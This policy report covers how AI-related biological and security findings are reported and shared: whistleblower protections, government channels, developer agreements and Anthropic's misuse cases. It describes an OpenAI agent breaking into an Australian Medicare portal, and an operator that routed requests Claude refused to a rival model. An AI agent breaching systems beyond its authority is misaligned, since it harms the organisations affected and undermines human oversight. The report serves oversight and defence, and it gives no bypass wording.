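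| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security staff document the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email |
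| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

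Neither explanation mentions legal risk. A company facing possible legal action would have reason to leave it out, but the case is only weak evidence that fear of liability delays reports. It better supports a reporting deadline that applies even when a company has incomplete information. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies the affected party before it fully understands an incident, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI made this change without any new law, although the political damage from the first delay may have contributed. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

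Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. A penalty matters less to a company that expects to escape it. If officials caught only one skipped test in ten, the penalty of 1 in the worked example would have an expected value of 0.1, and the penalty would have to exceed 4 to make even a protected test worth running. Concealed biological results would be harder to catch than the Medicare breach because they leave no trace on another organisation's computers.

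## What can employees disclose, and to whom, when a company does not report?

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. This can protect employees who disclose a biological danger that the company itself has no duty to report. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, sometimes including those who go to the press. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI employees.

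### Whom SB 53 protects

The strongest protection in SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biologist who tests a developer's models would probably qualify, because a mass killing with a weapon that the model helped to make would be such an incident. It is less clear which other employees qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that a court might limit the definition to part of a developer's safety team or extend it to anyone who works on information security. Contractors are not covered, so the outside testing firm's staff in the example finding would have no protection under SB 53, although they saw the same transcripts as the developer's biologists.

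The law also applies only to frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without announcing it, and their employees might not know whether the law protects them.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
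- the developer has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency and reporting.

Employees who report a danger do not have to be right, but they need grounds for expecting a disaster as large as the law specifies, such as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and worries that people who cannot estimate how much harm a new kind of danger would cause will keep quiet. Employees can more easily judge whether there has been a violation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also lets any employee of the developer report a suspected violation to a government agency.

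SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not on the list, although it receives the companies' own reports. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told Cal OES about a violation of the law, but the employee would not have the same protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

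Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not specifying whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the federal one. The rest of the statute mostly settles this, because it requires "the Attorney General" to send the California Legislature a yearly report on employees' disclosures, which only the state official would do. In any case, the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority.

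### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused.

According to LawAI, an employee who acts in good faith but lacks reasonable cause may use the channel under this lower standard, but has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the employee. If only a handful of biologists had seen a result, their managers could probably guess who reported it.

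An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees because the motive is often disputed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns were not about the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, so its rule on proving motive might not have helped her.

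Courts can issue a temporary order against the developer while a case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue one, courts must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The court may also make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, so for a large developer the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit.

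The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the reports reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or public safety. The summary may therefore show how many people came forward but not whether any of them wrote about biology.

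### The EU's rules and the AI Office tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through work. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer retaliation in their own jobs. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They may report to the authorities without telling the company first.

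The directive sets no minimum number of deaths, but it does require a breach. Releasing a model with a known, dangerous gap in its safeguards could count as one, because Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office has its own reporting tool, which the Commission launched in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send reports and documents anonymously, in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. The Commission's separate tool for general complaints is not anonymous.

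For its first eight months, the European Commission's whistleblower tool offered confidentiality but no matching right against retaliation. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act only from August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the directive might have protected them before then if the conduct also broke another EU law it covered.

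Under the Code of Practice, it is a sign of a healthy risk culture when a signatory does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe is true about systemic risks. Signatories make this commitment to the Commission, so an employee probably could not sue a company for breaking it.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was also still pending. If Congress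 does not pass the whistleblower bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect employees who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no 50-victim threshold. Sayidali and colleagues argue that its standard suits uncertain AI risks better than California's, and note that federal law has applied it to government employees for decades.

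The bill covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects disclosures to members and committees of Congress, among others. An employee who wins a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and damages, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into arbitration first.

The bill may have a gap for biology because its protected recipients outside Congress are regulators, law enforcement agencies and the Attorney General, and CAISI is none of these. California's looser phrase, "a federal authority", would probably include CAISI.

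### What people have done so far

No report of biological risk through the California or EU channels appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because both channels are confidential, California's first summary is not due until 2027, and the Commission's page for its reporting tool gives no usage figures.

The known cases concern whether employees may speak out at all. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers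 complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

### An employee who holds the example finding

Suppose the developer in the example released the model without closing the gap and described its safeguards as strong in its public summary. One of its biologists in California wants to tell someone. The biologist would have much less to report if the company had closed the gap, as it did in the original example, because most of the danger would be gone and the company might have broken no rule.

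| Recipient | Protection from retaliation | What to disclose at first |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes, for a catastrophic risk or a violation | The conclusion, the company's public statement, and where it keeps the test records |
| CAISI or another federal agency | Probably the same | The same, with transcripts only on request and by secure means |
| AI Office | Doubtful for someone employed in California | What the Model Report leaves out |
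| Congress | Unclear | The conclusion |
| Journalist | None under SB 53 | Nothing that would help people find the gap |

**The state Attorney General.** The company could dispute that help with one stage of work amounts to a catastrophic risk. The biologist has a better case against the public summary, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting the summary as a suspected violation also helps protect the biologist if the report reveals trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover a warning about a lawful danger. The company might sue over such a warning, and the biologist would have to argue that the lawsuit was itself illegal retaliation.

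A nondisclosure agreement would not stop the biologist, because SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent protected disclosures. But the law sets no security standard for how the Attorney General's office handles what employees send, and the office may have nobody who can interpret a transcript about a pathogen. The biologist should therefore leave the transcripts at the company, where state lawyers can seek them if they open an investigation.

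**A federal agency.** CAISI is the federal body best placed to understand the finding. If the developer has federal contracts, another law may protect employees of the company and its subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health to certain officials. A court might require some connection with the contract, however. The biologist could also go to the SEC if the company had misled investors about its safeguards. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports.

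**The AI Office** is the only recipient on the list that could have the model restricted. The biologist would need to tell it very little, because it should already have the developer's Model Report. If the biologist said that the report omits a known bypass, officials could demand the missing records from the company.

The biologist is in a weaker legal position than the AI Office. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures only to American officials and lawyers, SB 53 does not list foreign regulators as recipients, and a European whistleblower law may not protect an employee fired in California. US export rules may also require a licence to send unpublished technical details about some pathogens abroad. The biologist's main protection would be anonymity. A colleague in the company's Paris or Dublin office could make the same report much more safely.

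**Congress.** LawAI doubts whether members of Congress count as a "federal authority". An employee who testified to a committee about a suspected violation would have clearer protection, because section 1102.5 covers testimony to public bodies conducting an inquiry. Such inquiries may soon be common, since incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Giving hazardous details to a member of Congress can be risky, however, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing.

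If the biologist goes to a journalist, the company could dismiss them and try to enforce its nondisclosure agreement, because SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. The EU directive does protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. But it excuses them from a duty of secrecy only if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. A newspaper can report that a company misled the public without printing the wording of the bypass or any of the model's answers, although even that story could lead people to look for a gap that is still open.

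### If the finding were classified

Now suppose CAISI's testers had found the gap, the government had classified their account, and a company engineer with a security clearance had read it to repair the safeguards. The engineer believes the repair does not work.

Classification would rule out most of the earlier recipients. The engineer could not send the account to the California Attorney General, because federal law overrides SB 53 and the agency decides which state officials may see its classified information. The engineer could not send it to the AI Office either, because the agreement between the EU and the United States on classified information covers exchanges between governments, not disclosures by individuals. Giving the account to a journalist could be a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted a public interest defence.

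The engineer could still warn the agency that classified the account, or its inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. Both can receive classified information, but only through secure systems, not ordinary email or a public hotline. Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so this procedure would probably not apply.

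One of CAISI's own testers could reach Congress more easily. Federal employees may give Congress evidence of a substantial danger to public health. They may do so even if the evidence is classified, as long as the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. That rule does not cover the company's engineer, who would have to rely on the inspector general to inform Congress.

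A colleague without a clearance might have more freedom. If the developer's own red team had separately recorded the same gap, SB 53 would still protect a report that the colleague based on the company's unclassified record. The cleared engineer could not safely make the same report, because it would be hard to prove that it came from the unclassified record.

The engineer could also challenge the classification. Executive Order 13526 allows anyone with authorised access to the information to do this in good faith, and requires agencies to protect challengers from retribution. It also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment to an organisation. If the challenge succeeded, the engineer could take an unclassified version to the Attorney General. But the agency normally has 60 days to give its first written response, and the developer might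 release the model before then.

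## Who else learns of a finding after it has been reported?

Officials who receive a finding may pass some of it on to other agencies, but whether rival developers learn of it depends mostly on a voluntary agreement among six companies.

A warning often needs to reach people beyond its first recipient. The developer in the example finding closed the gap in its own safeguards, but the same wording might still work on another company's model. If the model helped with a stage of work that starts with buying DNA, companies that make DNA to order could watch for suspicious purchases. Health agencies could check whether they have tests and treatments for the pathogen. If a real customer had asked the dangerous questions, the police might need to know who that customer was. Developers do not control these defences, so they strengthen them mainly by sharing information and resources, as the Frontier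 Model Forum notes.

### What officials may pass on

California's rule on forwarding employees' reports also covers reports of critical safety incidents. After weighing the same risks, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither is required to, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA.

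This power does not cover the summaries of internal-use assessments. If a summary described an alarming biological ability, SB 53 would not expressly allow Cal OES to tell the state's health department. The example finding is not an incident, so there would be no incident report to forward. If an incident report did go to a federal agency, California's exemption from records requests would not protect that copy, and the agency would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

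Other developers are not on SB 53's list of recipients. They may learn something from the yearly incident report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor, first due on January 1, 2027. But that report will combine and anonymise incidents, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, so developers cannot learn about a particular bypass from it.

Federal agencies may generally share controlled unclassified information with one another for a lawful government purpose, unless a law or a special marking forbids it. The agreement between a developer and CAISI may set tighter limits on sharing results that the developer volunteers. Agencies can also learn of results by testing together. In November 2024 the institute that became CAISI formed a taskforce for joint testing with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes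 of Health.

It is harder to tell what happens under Executive Order 14409, because the White House is keeping the voluntary testing framework secret. A group led by the National Security Agency developed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. It is unclear whether a tester who noticed a biological danger while checking a model's hacking skills would tell anyone in public health.

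Sharing across borders is even more limited. The AI Office may send confidential information only to regulators in countries with a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to work together on tests, but at the time it was unclear what they could legally tell each other.

### The agreement among developers

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI, as the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026).

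The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). The developer in the example could therefore share the wording of the bypass and the biologists' scores, but it would not have to, because the agreement is voluntary.

In its *Progress Update* (2026), the Forum reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on biological questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, and to build data sets for testing how models answer them. The update does not specify how many reports members exchanged or whether any concerned a new biological capability. A member might be much more willing to share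 a jailbreak, a problem every company has, than evidence that its own new model is dangerous.

The Forum plans to try sharing findings with other frontier companies. Until it does, a developer such as xAI or Mistral would miss a warning unless a member contacted it directly. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement is not public, which makes it hard to judge how anyone would enforce it.

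Members can also brief officials. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such briefings as voluntary and often informal, with both sides deciding what is useful to share.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. The wording of a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards might fit that purpose, but a study of how much a model helps biologists would not. For biology, the plan proposed that government and industry create a way for DNA manufacturers to share data about suspicious customers, which would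 help them spot dangerous buyers but would not tell them what a new model can do.

### A proposed clearinghouse

In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a system that would connect all these groups, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They adapted it from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that defenders can act before attackers learn of it. Their version has these steps:

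1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder may be the developer, a tester it hired, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, ideally a government office. A standard form covers the tests, their results and the planned safeguards. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which thieves might want.
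3. The coordinator decides what kind of danger the report concerns and how urgent it is.
4. The coordinator sends the report to a working group of agencies that officials have already assigned to that danger. For biology, the departments of Defense and Health and Human Services would lead.
5. The working group checks the finding and plans a response with companies and others who can help.
6. If the danger could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council take over the coordination.

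O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented biological case. Outside researchers test an AI design tool before its release and find that it could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The working group confirms the finding in a military laboratory and asks the developer to restrict access. Agencies and DNA manufacturers then develop better ways to screen orders, while other officials explore using the tool to design vaccines. In the scenario, many more people could have a similar tool within six to twelve months, so the early warning gives defenders that long to prepare.

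Officials would find the example finding harder to confirm, because uplift studies cannot use real weapons tasks.

The paper estimates that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, not counting what the other agencies would spend on responding. The paper considers several places to house the office, including the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Companies might be less afraid to report to the institute because it was not a regulator.

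A central office makes it clear where to report a finding, but it also gives thieves an obvious target. The paper therefore recommends that the office collect only what it needs to sort the reports. It also warns that vague definitions could lead companies either to flood the office with trivial reports to avoid liability or to hold back reports that they feared would fall outside any legal protection.

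### What exists of it now

Versions of some parts of this system now exist. The Forum's agreement lets some developers warn each other, CAISI tests models, and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. But the main mandatory part in 2024, reporting to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, has ended. None of these channels carries reports from every kind of finder to agencies that must respond.

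A federal incident law might not fill the gap. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California does, since it includes the theft of a model's weights even when nobody is hurt, but the example finding would still not qualify.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News covered it the same day in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Five of the cases concern biology. They show how one developer decided what to tell the public, officials and its rivals, although they are not red-team results because they involved real users rather than testers. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish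 evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

| Work involved | What Anthropic's classifiers did | Whom Anthropic says it told |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus that mosquitoes spread | Blocked the requests that began the investigation | Affected AI companies and government authorities |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on weaker models | No recipient named for this case |
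| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Did not block a grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour | No recipient named for this case |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Mostly did not intervene | No recipient named for this case |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly did not intervene | No recipient named for this case |

Anthropic banned the accounts. It did not name the countries or institutions, or give details of the techniques, and it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's evidence is more ambiguous, because the same research could lead to vaccines or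 painkillers.

The mosquito-borne virus case shows why a developer may need to warn its rivals. The scientists used a platform that resold access to AI models, and its operator arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions that Claude refused. A ban by Anthropic alone would have left the competitor's model available. The operator also regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans.

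Anthropic does not name the companies or authorities it told, or say what it sent them or whether they acted. It says of the report as a whole that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so readers cannot tell whether it did so for the other four biological cases. The public learned of the mosquito-borne virus case about four months after Anthropic finished its first investigation in May. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of the five cases to Cal OES, because no known harm resulted.

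Warning a government is also awkward when it supports the research in question. Anthropic linked most of the cases to state-supported research, so the authorities in those countries might already have known about the work. A developer would have to choose which other governments to tell, and would be giving them information from customers' private conversations. Anthropic feared that identifying the scientists could put them at risk.

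### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to O'Brien and colleagues, uncertainty about this law was one of the main reasons developers did not share test results with each other in 2024. The Forum says its arrangements ensure compliance.

Companies that share the wording of a bypass should face little antitrust risk, because the information has nothing to do with prices and helps each of them make a safer product. An agreement among rivals to delay their releases, or to refuse the same biological questions, would be riskier because customers would have less choice.

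Cybersecurity has clearer rules. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 law that limits companies' liability for such sharing also exempts it from antitrust law. That law doesn't cover the biologists' scores. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan for sharing them beforehand, though its answer would not bind a court.

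### Consent and trade secrets

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that receives classified information from another agency can normally forward it to other cleared agencies, but the originating agency can mark it so that recipients must ask first. If CAISI classified its testers' account of a bypass and marked it this way, health officials who received it could not forward it without CAISI's consent.

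A developer can impose a similar condition on unclassified material by contract. It might give CAISI its transcripts only if CAISI promised to ask its permission before sharing them. Such a promise would encourage the developer to report, but it would also let the developer block a warning to a rival.

The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a contract that, for example, lets CAISI send the wording of a bypass to other developers after two weeks, even if the first developer still objects. The CERT Coordination Center, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further. It normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after telling the maker, even if the maker has not fixed it. For a biological bypass, telling only other developers would be much safer than publishing it.

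Advance consent would also keep CAISI officials from breaking the Trade Secrets Act when they warn a rival. The developer could permit CAISI to share the wording and a general description of the test, but not the tasks.

### More readers, more risk

Each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader of a transcript independently has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year. With 10 readers, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. With 500 readers, it is about 39%.

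The risk depends on how many people read a finding and which parts they read. Most recipients do not need the transcripts, so the example finding could be divided as follows.

| Recipient | Conclusion | Method | Hazardous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists at CAISI or the AI Office | Yes | In full | Transcripts, for a few named readers |
| Other frontier developers | Yes | The type of test, so that they can run a similar one | The wording of the bypass, but not the biological answers |
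| Health agencies | Yes, with the pathogen and the stage of work | A summary of the scores | Transcripts only for specialists who plan treatments or vaccines |
| DNA manufacturers | Only if the danger involves buying DNA | None | The kind of order to look for |
| Police | A short warning | None | None, unless a real user is under investigation |
| Governor and legislators | Yes | A summary | None |

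Other developers should get the wording before the public hears that a gap existed. They can also act on it fastest, because a company can test its own model against a known wording within hours, while a DNA manufacturer may need months to change its screening. The private work on the protein study, for example, took ten months.
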